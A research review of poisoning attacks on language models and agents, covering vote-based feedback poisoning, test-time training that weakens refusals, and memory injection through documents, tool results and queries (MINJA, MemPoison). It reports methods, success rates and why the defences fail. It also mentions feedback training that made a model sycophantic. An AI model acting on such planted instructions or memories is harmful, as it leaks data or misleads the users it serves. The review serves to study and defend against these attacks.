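Microsoft advertised Tay as a system that learned. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, Tay's website promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", and linked this to a more personalised experience. That could just as easily mean storing notes about one user as updating weights shared by everyone. Outside Microsoft, Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, called Tay an experiment in "real-time machine learning", and *TayTweets with Trolls*, published by Harvard's D3 Institute, states that Tay used people's replies to refine its conversational model.

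Tay produced some of the tweets with its repeat function. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter reports that when a user tweeted "repeat after me", Tay tweeted the accompanying message. Copying an input requires no change to the model's state, so these tweets aren't evidence of runtime poisoning. They would have become poisoned training data only if Microsoft had then trained Tay on them, and the public statements don't say that it did.

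eWeek also reports that Tay went on to produce offensive conversations of its own. Changed weights could explain those, but so could the text of the current conversation or the data on which Microsoft originally built Tay. On 30 March, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally put the bot back online during testing, and it posted drug-related tweets. This doesn't show that anything from the first day had persisted.

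### Votes on a random choice

A user who wants to poison the slower loop has to influence answers that the model writes. In *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), the attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true sentence and a false one, then upvotes the false sentence when it appears or downvotes the true one. If the developer trains on these votes, the model becomes more likely to produce the false sentence even when nobody asks for a random choice.

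The random choice matters because upvoting has little average effect when the model almost always or almost never gives the false sentence. Suppose the model gives the false sentence with probability $p$ and the true one otherwise. The attacker can then upvote the false sentence in a fraction $p$ of attempts, and in ordinary gradient training each upvote raises that sentence's score in proportion to $1-p$. The average increase per attempt is therefore proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p=0.5$, 0.09 at $p=0.9$, and 0 if the model never gives the false sentence.

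Hilel and colleagues trained mainly with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from single upvotes and downvotes. For one answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the loss is

$$L=1-\sigma\big(f\beta\,[r-z_0]\big),\qquad r=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $f$ is 1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote, and $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The term $r$ measures how much more likely the answer is under the current model than under a fixed copy of the original, and $z_0$ measures how far the model has moved from that copy overall. The constant $\beta$ was 0.1. If an upvoted answer becomes ten times more likely while $z_0$ stays at 0, $r$ is 2.30 and the loss falls only from 0.50 to 0.44, so training continues to make the answer more likely. The formula includes no information about who voted or whether the prompt dictated the answer.

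In the main experiment, the researchers trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 2,000 records. Of these, 200 were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. The false claim concerned an invented animal called a wag. The researchers then asked the model two-choice questions and counted how often it preferred the false answer.

| What the attacker could do | False answers preferred |
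|---|---|
| No attack | 5% |
| Vote on a random choice | 51% |
| The same, with the target question added to the prompt | 65% |
| Write the training answers directly | 97% |

Accuracy on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, stayed at about 60%. A developer who checked a new version only with a test like this would not notice the false claim.

Hilel and colleagues also planted false financial headlines, for example that Apple had cancelled a new iPhone. With 2,000 ordinary records, 1,000 poisoned ones raised the model's preference for the false headline from 26.75% to 85%. With 10,000 ordinary records, it rose from 32% to 73%. They conclude that success depends mainly on the number of poisoned records rather than their share. But having five times as many ordinary records cut the increase from about 58 percentage points to 41, so dilution did weaken the attack. The current version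 of the paper attributes the 73% to a 1:100 dilution, whereas an earlier version attributes it to 1,000 poisoned records among 10,000 ordinary ones.

The ordinary feedback used in the experiment also favoured the attack. It came from a collection Zephyr had already trained on, which the researchers picked because it would hardly change the model. Real users would supply new feedback, including honest votes on answers about the same company, which might counteract the attack more strongly.

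### When the model answers freely

The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. For the invented animal and the false headlines, the model answered from what it had learned before the attack, even when 2,000 of 5,000 records were poisoned. When 5,000 of 10,000 records were poisoned, the poison appeared in 16% of answers. The 65% in the table therefore doesn't measure how often a poisoned chatbot would tell people about wags.

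Insecure code was easier to plant. The researchers rewarded programs that switched off a certificate check, which confirms that a program has connected to the right server. With 200 poisoned records out of 2,000, the flaw appeared in 60% of freely written answers. Hilel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to train a model to favour something it can already do than to teach it a new fact.

The paper also tests the attack with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. The attack still worked, but the effect was only about 11% on two-choice questions and 5% in free answers. The paper calls this comparable to KTO, but KTO produced effects of 51% and 65% from the same kind of data.

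No other group appears to have published a direct replication. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a related DPO experiment in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned to make a model criticise AI whenever a trigger appeared. The models learned to prefer the poisoned answers, but this preference carried over only partly to the answers they wrote themselves. In *DPOison-VL* (2026), poisoning 2% of the pairs was enough for a high success rate in models that process images and text. That attacker crafted the training pairs and selected the most effective ones, which a person voting in a chat window can't do.

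*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) gives some support to the idea that the absolute number matters. 250 poisoned documents compromised models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters to a similar degree, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. But the attacker supplied whole documents, so a developer can't use the figure of 250 to work out how many votes an attack would need.

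### What would make voting attacks harder

A developer could reject conversations in which the answer appears word for word in the prompt. This would catch the attack that used a random choice between two sentences, but it would also reject many harmless requests to proofread or quote a text. It would miss the coding attack, where the prompt named only the setting to change and the model wrote the rest.

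Limiting the votes from each account would make the attack harder, because one person could otherwise supply all 200 poisoned records. Qwen, another model that Hilel and colleagues tested, gave the requested false answer 46.67% of the time, so getting 200 false answers to upvote would take about 430 attempts. If the developer counted at most ten votes per account, the attacker would need at least 20 accounts. Among a company's billions of tokens of feedback, those votes might also carry too little weight to matter, but the largest experiment used only about 11,000 records, so it doesn't show whether they would.

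*SAFER* (2025) examines the reward model, a separate model that some developers train on people's preferences and use to score answers. The method finds features inside the reward model that relate to safety and uses them to choose which preference labels to flip. Flipping between 0.5% and 5% of selected labels made the model worse at judging safety but largely preserved its judgement of ordinary chat. The same features can help developers clean preference data, but this cleaning addresses labels about safety, and a false claim about an animal may not affect those features at all.

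Hilel and colleagues used a program to assemble their poisoned records and didn't test a commercial service. They acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate, and they contacted major providers about the attack.

### Training on every message

A language model can also learn from a message without any vote. It predicts each token from the ones before it, and the next token in the text shows how good the prediction was. Ordinary text therefore supplies a training signal directly, unlike the unlabelled images that TENT and TTT train on.

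Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, built a test chat service that answers each message and then trains on it. The service first calculates how poorly the model predicts the message:

$$s_t=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens. If $s_t$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the training loss for that message gets the weight

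$$w_t=\lambda e^{s_t-\tau}$$

and otherwise the service skips the update. It then takes one training step on an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while the main weights stay fixed. The adapter lasts until the session ends.

With the published setting of $\lambda=0.1$, a message that scores 3.5 gets a weight of 3.3 when $\tau=0$ and 0.16 when $\tau=3$. This twentyfold difference changed the attack's success by at most four percentage points, probably because the training method, AdamW, divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, which largely cancels any factor common to all the losses. An operator probably can't make such a service safe just by scaling down the loss.

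The attacker sends eleven messages that lead gradually from a harmless question towards a harmful one, and then makes the harmful request. Gradual escalation can also work on a model with fixed weights, so the researchers sent the same messages to a frozen copy. They did this for 100 harmful requests. Another language model scored each final answer from 1 to 10, and an attack counted as successful if the answer scored at least 7.

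| Model | One answer: frozen / updating | At least one success in ten answers: frozen / updating |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59% / 72% | 67% / 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% / 63% | 69% / 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% / 31% | 20% / 51% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13% / 23% | 19% / 43% |

Most of the increase disappeared when the service answered the attacker's messages but trained on other text, whether harmless text on the same topic or harmful text on another topic. Two other attacks that lead up to the harmful request through innocent-looking messages gained no consistent advantage from the updates.

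A further test on Qwen3-8B kept the adapter but removed the conversation. The chance of at least one harmful answer in ten answers rose from 5% with the original adapter to 35% with the poisoned one, so part of the attack's effect came from the changed weights. The effect was mostly limited to the session's own request, for which 8% of individual answers were harmful, compared with 2.1% for the other 99 requests.

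The service discards the adapter after each session, so only the attacker receives the harmful answer. Feng and colleagues didn't test an adapter shared among customers, or one trained on a hostile document that an innocent user pasted into a message.

### Checking the message or the weights

Feng and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard, a model that labels unsafe text, flagged all 100 attacks before the final request, after an average of between six and seven messages. The test covered only attack sessions, so it doesn't show how many harmless conversations the filter would interrupt. The attacker also hadn't written the messages to evade the filter.

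A detector that examined the weights did much worse. The detector, from *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026), compares how well a model predicts 100 harmful answers before and after an update. In that paper's tests, it caught every attack and raised false alarms in at most 2% of harmless cases. In Feng and colleagues' sessions with Qwen3-8B, it caught none of the 100 attacks, 73 of which had succeeded. It checks for a consistent change across many harmful topics, but each session had mainly changed the model's response to one topic.

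Antonelli and colleagues attacked models that return to their original weights after each answer, so their experiments did not measure how long poisoning lasts. A small amount of training was enough to weaken refusals. Before training, an average of 4% of requests produced at least one harmful answer in ten. Training on the harmful request alone raised that share to 17%, and it reached 95% when the attacker also supplied five examples that began with agreement to a harmful request. The researchers excluded garbled answers because an automatic judge had wrongly classed all 50 garbled examples they collected as harmful.

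### Learning from the majority answer

*Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) studied updates that accumulate over many prompts. In test-time reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers to a question, and training rewards the ones that match the most common result. If 40 of 64 answers give the same wrong result, training rewards those 40 and gives no reward to any correct answers.

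The researchers trained five small models on mathematics problems mixed with harmful requests, which made up 37.5% of the prompts. They drew the harmful requests from three collections and tested the models on requests held back from training. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and collection, the models gave fewer harmful answers after training. Most answers to the injected requests were refusals, so the majority vote rewarded refusing. In one combination, where the model already complied with most requests, harmful answers rose from 82% to 94%.

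All 15 combinations did worse at mathematics than the same model trained without the harmful requests. One Llama model scored 0% instead of 14%. An attacker who only wants to make such a system less useful may therefore succeed even while the system becomes better at refusing. Harmless instructions, by contrast, raised the rate of harmful answers in all five models, by 2 to 16 percentage points.

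The strongest attack put a harmful request and a mathematics problem in the same prompt, so that the model could earn its reward while answering both. Harmful answers from Llama-3-8B rose from about 1% to 45% on one test set. A filter that rewarded only numerical results failed against this attack because the mathematics problem had a numerical answer. But when the researchers built the combined prompts from a different collection, the same model's rate of harmful answers rose at first and then returned to its original level.

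The published settings imply that these models also trained about 20 times on a mixed set of roughly 130 prompts, while a live service might learn from each message only once. The experiments show that changes persist into later questions, but they don't show that a few messages from one customer could cause those changes.

In continual fine-tuning, a developer or user repeatedly trains a released model on new data. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) plants a backdoor before release and then trains the model on clean data, programming tasks and mathematics. The attacker has no influence over that later training, so the study tests whether old poison survives updates, not whether users can add new poison through them.

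None of these studies measures how one person's messages affect another user of a live language model. The image results can't be used to estimate this, because training an adapter to predict text is so unlike adapting a classifier that the same share of poisoned inputs could have very different effects.

### What developers say they do

Cursor's account is clear evidence that a company retrains a deployed language model on its users' behavior. Cursor reports measuring, among other things, whether users keep suggested edits in their code and whether they send dissatisfied replies. A malicious customer could influence these signals without submitting a rating, for example by keeping insecure edits, although Jackson and colleagues report no such attack.

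Training on user feedback can harm a model even when users vote honestly. Hilel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 disclosure that training on feedback had unexpectedly made a model "sycophantic", meaning too eager to flatter and agree.

These accounts describe training between versions. They don't establish whether any leading chatbot changes its weights during a conversation. Antonelli and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that no dedicated service for test-time training was available, so they used Tinker, a commercial service for fine-tuning models. After ten training steps there, GPT-OSS 120B gave at least one harmful answer in ten to every request they tested, for less than two dollars. The result shows how easily training can remove refusals, but Tinker customers order the training openly, so it doesn't show that an ordinary chat user could do the same.

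## How a poisoned input gets written into an agent's memory

When an agent saves text from a message in one session, that text can change its answers to other users in later sessions, even if the agent's weights stay fixed.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe such an agent with two formulas:

$$M_t=U(M_{t-1},\tau_t)$$

$$c_t=\rho(M_{t-1},x_t)$$

The subscript $t$ now numbers sessions instead of single inputs. $M_t$ is the memory after session $t$, and $\tau_t$ is the record of that session: the user's request, the agent's actions, the results its tools returned and its final answer. The update rule $U$ turns this record into changes to the memory. When a session begins, the retrieval procedure $\rho$ uses the request $x_t$ to select stored items $c_t$, which the agent adds to the request before the model answers.

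Much of $\tau_t$ may come from people other than the user. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without a memory might obey and leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the claim as a preference might leak every later invoice, long after the email has left its input.

### What the agent stores

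The simplest memory is a raw log, which keeps every exchange word for word. Other systems use a language model to extract short facts from the log, such as a user's preferred airline, or to compress a long conversation into a summary. Agents can also store past solutions, each with the request, the steps taken and the result, and imitate them when a similar request arrives. Some turn a successful task into a "skill", a set of instructions to follow next time. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, consider skills an especially harmful place for poison because they directly control what the agent does.

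This processing often rewords poison without removing it. Yang and colleagues put one malicious instruction in a tool result and inspected the memory after the session. They counted the instruction as stored if the memory contained an exact copy, a reworded version or a fragment of its meaning. With GPT-5.6 Luna, four of the five memory systems stored it in about 98% or 99% of runs. The fifth, Mem0, which extracts facts, stored it in 60.75%. These rates may overstate the danger, since a fragment can be harmless.

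Harmless material already in memory didn't stop the systems from storing the poison. After about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation, the same four systems still stored it over 95% of the time. Mem0 stored it less than half the time, about as often as in comparable runs without the earlier conversations. The earlier material had more effect on retrieval, when the poison had to compete with it.

### Routes into the session record

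An attacker who uses the same agent as the victim can put poisoned input into $\tau_t$ by talking to the agent. This requires the agent's users to share one memory, as when hospital staff use one agent or a workplace assistant serves a group chat. An attacker who has taken over a colleague's account could do the same.

If each user has a separate memory, the attacker can plant the poison in a document or web page that the victim's agent will read. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack called eTAMP in which the attacker controls only a web page and never communicates with the agent.

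Poisoned inputs can also arrive in tool results. An agent may search a database, check a calendar or open a message, and any of these can return text that an outsider wrote. This overlaps with the document route, since agents often open documents with tools. But a user who asks about tomorrow's meetings hasn't chosen to open the attacker's text and may never see it. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) also test messages from other agents.

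### What makes an agent write

Dash and colleagues identify four events that lead an agent to write to its memory. The agent may follow an explicit instruction to remember something, or a general policy in its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), such as saving relevant information. It may also summarise a session when the session ends or the text gets too long for the model's input, or turn a completed task into a skill.

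The danger of memory poisoning has been traced to nine weaknesses. Two are in the model, which can't reliably tell instructions from data or keep track of where a piece of text came from. Two are in the prompts, which are vague about what to save and don't tell the model to separate trusted from untrusted text when summarising. The other five are in the system's design. Text from every source shares one input, and nothing checks an entry before the system stores it. An attacker can make a document long enough to trigger a summary while the poison is still present. The system saves new skills without inspecting them, and an agent that refines its skills treats any step that ran without an error as sound, even if the step is harmful.

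Dash and colleagues attacked two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running GPT-OSS-120B. The attacker controlled only outside content, such as emails and files. The injection success rate below, which Dash and colleagues call attack success, is the share of attempts that left the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it in the agent's memory. "Later effect" is the share of those successful writes that influenced a related request in a new session.

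| What the outside text does | OpenClaw: injection / later effect | Hermes: injection / later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the agent to remember something | 18.25% / 44.23% | 42.67% / 86.33% |
| Tells it to save something once the user gives a common reply, such as "yes" | 67.89% / 13.79% | 76.00% / 92.76% |
| Repeats a claim so that a summary will keep it | 45.10% / 11.31% | 85.17% / 69.86% |
| States a plausible false fact | 8.33% / 5.93% | 64.50% / 42.12% |
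| Describes an invented past success | 31.67% / 11.72% | 73.33% / 35.45% |
| Adds a harmful step to a task that becomes a skill | Not applicable | 58.33% / 61.67% |

Multiplying the two rates gives the chance that an attempt succeeds from start to finish. That chance is about 0.5% on OpenClaw and 27% on Hermes for a plausible false fact, and about 9% and 70% for the instruction that waits for a common reply.

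Hermes has a more permissive policy than OpenClaw on what to save, and summarises once its memory reaches 2,200 characters. It also puts its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw looks up memories only when the agent calls a search tool. Dash and colleagues conclude that agents which write and retrieve more freely are easier to poison. On average, Hermes stored poison about twice as often as OpenClaw, and an item stored in Hermes was nearly four times as likely to have a later effect. Automatic retrieval may therefore have added more to the danger than the permissive writing policy did, but the two agents differ in other ways too, so comparing them can't settle this.

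The results also come from a single model. In many tests, the researchers gave the agent the outside text directly, labeled it as external data, and told the agent not to trust it. A real agent might receive the same text from a tool without any such warning.

### MINJA: poisoning through queries alone

Attacks that require only ordinary conversation are especially worrying for a shared agent, since any user could carry them out. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) developed one called MINJA in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. An earlier attack, AgentPoison, relied on the attacker being able to write to the memory directly.

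MINJA exploits agents that save past solutions in memory as examples. Suppose an attacker wants a medical agent to answer questions about patient A with patient B's data. The attacker asks an ordinary question about A and adds the false claim that A's records are now filed under B. The agent repeats this claim in its reasoning and looks up B. The system then stores the question with the reasoning.

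The attacker then repeats the question with shorter and shorter versions of the note. The agent retrieves its earlier poisoned records as examples, so it keeps reasoning the same way. Eventually the memory contains an ordinary question about A paired with a lookup of B. When a doctor later asks about A, the agent may retrieve that record and copy its reasoning.

Dong and colleagues tested a medical agent (EHRAgent), a shopping agent (RAP) and an agent that answers exam questions. They measured injection success as the share of attack queries that led the agent to produce the attacker's intended reasoning. They measured attack success as the share of answers to later questions about the victim patient, drug, product or term that contained that reasoning.

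| Task | Model | Injection success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap one patient for another in hospital records (MIMIC-III) | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Swap one medication for another in hospital records (eICU) | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Swap one product for another in a simulated shop (Webshop) | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Same | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Change answers to exam questions (MMLU) | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
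| Same | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

EHRAgent's memory started with four harmless records, and the other agents' memories started empty. In most of the attacks, the attacker sent 15 attack queries, each repeated in shortened forms, among 50 harmless queries from other users. The attacker therefore supplied at least 23% of the queries, a large share for one user of a busy service.

Raising the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100 reduced attack success from 68.9% to 31.1% on MIMIC-III, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% on eICU, and hardly changed it on Webshop. Dong and colleagues suggest that the drop was larger on MIMIC-III because its questions are short and similar for every patient, so the agent is more likely to retrieve a harmless record about another patient.

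They also asked GPT-4o to check queries for attacks. With instructions written specifically for the medical agent, it caught 261 of 270 attack queries on that agent but none on the other two. With general instructions to flag anything risky, it caught some attacks on every agent but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless MIMIC-III queries, too many for a hospital to use it as a filter.

### A re-test with correct memories already in place

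In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested MINJA on a medical agent whose memory already contained correct answers. They cite MINJA's attack success rate as over 70% on most datasets, but Dong and colleagues' table shows this for only two of the four.

The experiment used one pair of patients, one question about the length of a stay in intensive care, and 50 versions of the attacker's note. The agent retrieved the three stored items whose wording was closest to the question. In the first test, the memory was empty and the attacker sent two queries. In the second, the memory already held six correct records, four on general health questions and two about the victim patient.

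| Model | Attack success, empty memory | Attack success, six correct records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 6.67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.94% | 0% |

Doubling the number of attack queries to four made no significant difference. But when the agent retrieved ten items instead of three, attack success rose from 6% to 38% with GPT-4o-mini and from 0% to 27.27% with Llama. The memory contained only about ten items, six correct and four poisoned, so the agent was reading nearly all of it.

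The injection figures are harder to interpret because they may measure different things. With six correct records, Sunil and colleagues report injection success of 26.67% for GPT-4o-mini and 99.95% for Llama. They attribute the low figure to a failure of retrieval, as the agent seldom selected the poisoned records for the new question. For Llama, they describe injection as acceptance into memory. The low figure therefore doesn't show that the correct records kept poisoned ones out of memory.

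The results are less contradictory than they look, because Dong and colleagues' harmless queries never mentioned the victim, while two of Sunil and colleagues' correct records did. Sunil and colleagues' attacker also sent far fewer queries. Correct records about the same patient probably protect an agent better than a large store of unrelated ones. Sunil and colleagues infer that a hospital system with millions of records would be very hard to poison, but they didn't test a large memory, and a newly admitted patient would have no correct records to retrieve.

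Sunil and colleagues designed two defences. The first checks each query for suspicious phrases and each answer for dangerous code, and skips the query or refuses to store the result if the risk is too high. The second gives every candidate memory a trust score between 0 and 1, stores only those with high scores, and lowers the scores as the memories age. They ran the two together against 101 poisoned queries, but their results concern only the trust scores.

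With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidate memories, including the harmless ones. This kept out the poisoned ones, but a memory is useless if the agent saves nothing to it. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system rejected 69 of 151 candidates and stored the other 82, of which 54 were poisoned. All 82 had a perfect score of 1.0, so a check at retrieval with a threshold of 0.5 would have removed none of them.

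In each run, the same model acted as both the agent and its guard, so a claim that misled one could easily mislead the other. The scoring also compared the agent's answers with correct ones from the dataset, which a working hospital wouldn't have for a new question.

### Memories that keep only selected content

Both tests of MINJA used memories that store whole exchanges. A system that extracts facts instead may discard or reword parts of the attacker's text. *MemPoison* by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), which shares its title with a paper by Gao and colleagues, describes an attack designed to survive this process. The attack plants a false claim that takes effect when a later request contains a trigger phrase.

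When the memory system selects what to store, it can break such an attack by dropping the trigger as irrelevant, storing the trigger and the claim as separate facts, or paraphrasing the trigger so that it no longer matches the later request. The MemPoison attack links the trigger and the claim in one meaningful statement and makes the trigger resemble a name, since language models tend to copy names unchanged. The attacker also chooses the trigger using an embedding model, which represents texts as lists of numbers so that a system can compare their meanings. The lists for texts containing the trigger are close together and far from those for ordinary texts, so ordinary requests rarely retrieve the poison.

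Wang and colleagues tested personal, medical and financial agents, each with 2,000 harmless memories. By default, they planted one poisoned entry through a single message. They counted an injection as successful only if the memory kept both the trigger and the false claim. They measured attack success as how often the agent's answer followed the false claim when a later request contained the trigger. The ranges cover the three agents.

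| Memory system | MINJA: injection / attack success | MemPoison: injection / attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Stores text word for word | 100% / 6–45% | 100% / 92–99% |
| A-Mem | 44–72% / 11–26% | 98–100% / 89–90% |
| LangMem | 27–98% / 1–3% | 91–100% / 77–83% |
| Mem0 | 17–53% / 3–14% | 94–98% / 91–95% |

MINJA did poorly even when the memory kept every word, so selective storage explains only part of its low scores. The attack depends on building up many similar records for a particular kind of question, and a test with one poisoned entry gives it little chance to do that. The comparison still shows that extracting facts is weak protection against an attack designed to survive extraction. When Wang and colleagues removed the linking statement, attack success on Mem0 fell to zero, although the memory still kept both parts in about half of the attempts.

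The MemPoison attack also needs the trigger to appear in a later request. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could hide the trigger in a document that the victim asks the agent to read, but the attacker would then have to reach the victim twice.

Two common defences worked poorly. One rejects text to which a language model assigns a low probability. At its strictest setting, it reduced the attack's success rate to 40%, but the agent's accuracy on ordinary questions was only 71%, compared with 86% at the loosest setting. The other paraphrases both the memory and the request, and the attack still succeeded 77% to 89% of the time.

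Results varied widely by model in a test on Hermes, where the model decides what to save. The researchers presented a harmful medical recommendation as the user's own preference, then asked a related question in a new session. Three models stored the claim and followed it every time, while GPT-5.4 followed it 71% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 12%. In an earlier test, where a separate memory system did the writing and Claude only answered, the attack succeeded 88% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that safety training may work better when a model decides what to store than when it uses what is already stored. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the two tests also used different memory systems.

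### Documents that plant false memories

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studies how an attacker can plant a false memory in an assistant without ever talking to it. A user asks the assistant to process a document, and hidden instructions in the document lead the assistant to save something false about that user, such as a preference for a certain brand. The memory can influence later conversations that don't involve the document.

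The researchers searched for a template that could carry many different false memories. One language model proposed versions, the researchers tried them on an assistant, and another model explained the failures so that the first could improve the next version. They then tested the template on 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. The documents included news articles, legal filings and code. In 500 pairs the false memory concerned the user's preferences or the assistant's conversation, and in the other 200 it concerned actions such as handling files.

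In one setup, the assistant used a tool to save memories itself, and in the other, a separate memory manager monitored the conversation and selected what to save. Injection success is the share of attempts in which the saved memory had the meaning the attacker intended.

| Model | Assistant saves: conversation / actions | Separate manager saves: conversation / actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% / 97.0% | 80.4% / 61.5% |
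| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% / 91.5% | 75.0% / 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% / 6.5% | 13.6% / 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% / 67.0% | 54.2% / 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% / 81.0% | 78.8% / 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% / 88.5% | 86.4% / 82.5% |

A simpler attack put the false memory in an invented user review. It succeeded less than 5% of the time against each GPT model but 79% of the time against DeepSeek when the assistant saved a memory about the conversation. The software around the model also mattered. GPT-5.5 became less vulnerable when the researchers presented documents and the memory tool the way Claude's or Gemini's software does.

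Pulipaka and colleagues placed poisoned memories among harmless ones, then began new sessions to measure the later effects. The system retrieved a poisoned memory for 90% to 98% of related requests, depending on the model and the type of memory, and for at most 18% of unrelated requests. Once retrieved, the memory influenced 42% to 85% of conversations and 60% to 89% of tasks in which the agent could act.

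With related requests, the whole attack chain succeeded 41.0% to 73.9% of the time for conversations and 3.0% to 66.0% of the time for actions. The 3.0% figure is probably for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rarely saved false memories about actions but followed them 60% of the time once they were retrieved.

The researchers also tried 25 of their successful laboratory attacks on each of three public web interfaces. ChatGPT and Claude saved the false memory in 24 cases each, and Kimi in 22. The results confirm that real products are vulnerable, but they don't show how often a new attack would succeed, because the researchers tested only attacks that had already worked.

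Warnings in the system prompt gave uneven protection. GPT-5.4 still saved 96.8% of the false memories about conversation when given a simple warning not to save memories from outside content. A warning refined by automated search reduced the rate to 6.2% or less for every model, but Kimi's rate rose to 64.6% when the researchers adapted the attack to that warning. Marking outside text as untrusted lowered GPT-5.5's rate to 4.6%, but DeepSeek's remained at 78.8%.

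Scanning documents before the assistant read them looked more promising. The best scanner scored above 0.96 out of 1 at locating the hidden instructions. That result applies only to documents that contain such instructions, and attackers don't always need them.

### Why filters miss plausible facts

A network guide might state that staff normally re-enter their passwords on a certain website to stay connected. The sentence contains no command and doesn't mention memory, but an agent told to save useful information may store it and later send someone to an attacker's site. A true sentence about the company's real login page could be worded almost identically, so a filter can't separate the two without information about which website belongs to the company.

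Dash and colleagues tested four filters designed to catch prompt injection. The first column covers attacks that use commands or repeated claims (the first three rows of their earlier table). The second covers attacks that use false facts, invented past successes and harmful skills.

| Filter | Commands and repetition detected | Plausible content detected | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
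| PIGuard | 51.67% | 18.34% | 0.33% |
| DataFilter | 28.86% | 10.74% | 53.33% |
| CommandSans | 68.33% | 28.34% | 45.00% |
| PromptArmor | 84.44% | 42.50% | 1.00% |

PromptArmor did best, with an overall detection rate of 67.67%. If 10 of every 10,000 documents were poisoned, it would catch about seven and also flag about 100 harmless documents. Retraining PIGuard on memory poisoning raised its detection of plausible content to 46.66%, but its detection of the more obvious attacks fell slightly and its false alarm rate rose to 5.33%.

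An attacker can also divide the poison among several entries. In an example from Gao and colleagues, one message says a company has two systems for releasing software, another says the new one is faster, and a third gives an address for the new system that belongs to the attacker. Each message looks routine, but an agent that retrieves all three may send the company's software to the attacker. Gao and colleagues found that checking each entry for consistency before storing it greatly reduced attacks that used a single, openly harmful entry, but was unreliable against divided poison and against entries that do harm only in a particular later situation, such as preparing a monthly report. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) describes a similar attack on agents that learn from past tasks, in which every task and every stored experience is harmless by itself.

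Some false entries can be checked against another source. Sunil and colleagues suggest using the hospital's own database to check any claim that a patient's records have moved, which would expose the swap that MINJA relies on. An entry about a user's preferences is harder to check, because often only the user knows whether it is true.

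## When stored poison is retrieved and acted on

A false memory that gets past the filters does nothing until a later request brings it up and the agent follows it. The chance that an attempt ends in harm is therefore a product:

$$P(\text{harm})=P(W)\times P(R\mid W)\times P(A\mid R)$$

Here $W$ means that the agent writes the poison to memory, $R$ that it retrieves the poison for a later request, and $A$ that it acts on it. Suppose the agent writes 95% of the attacker's entries to memory, retrieves a written entry for a later request 30% of the time, and acts on 70% of the entries it retrieves. The chance of harm is then $0.95\times0.30\times0.70$, or about 0.20.

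A researcher could honestly report several success rates for this attack: 95% for writes, 70% for harmful actions among requests that retrieved the poison, and 20% for harmful actions among all attempts. The success rate also depends on how many requests follow the write. A written entry has a 0.21 chance of causing harm at each related request. If ten such requests follow and the chances are independent, the attack causes harm at least once with probability $0.95\times(1-0.79^{10})$, or about 0.86. The same attack can therefore affect 20% of requests and 86% of the memories it targets, so two published rates can't be compared until their denominators are known.

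### How a search picks memories

Most memory systems search by comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for the meanings of texts. They measure the angle between the list for the request and the list for each stored item:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

This score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It equals 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The system then returns the $k$ items with the highest scores, usually with no minimum score, so a poisoned item only has to outscore enough of the other items in the store to rank in the top $k$.

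A request about headaches and one about diabetes might have embeddings 60 degrees apart. A stored item purely about headaches would then score 1.00 for the headache request and 0.50 for the diabetes one, while an item about health in general, halfway between them, would score 0.87 for both. If the store also holds one good record on each illness, the general item never appears when the system returns one item, but appears for both requests when it returns two. An attacker targeting one subject therefore writes an entry close to the expected question, while an attacker trying to reach many requests writes an entry that lies between them.

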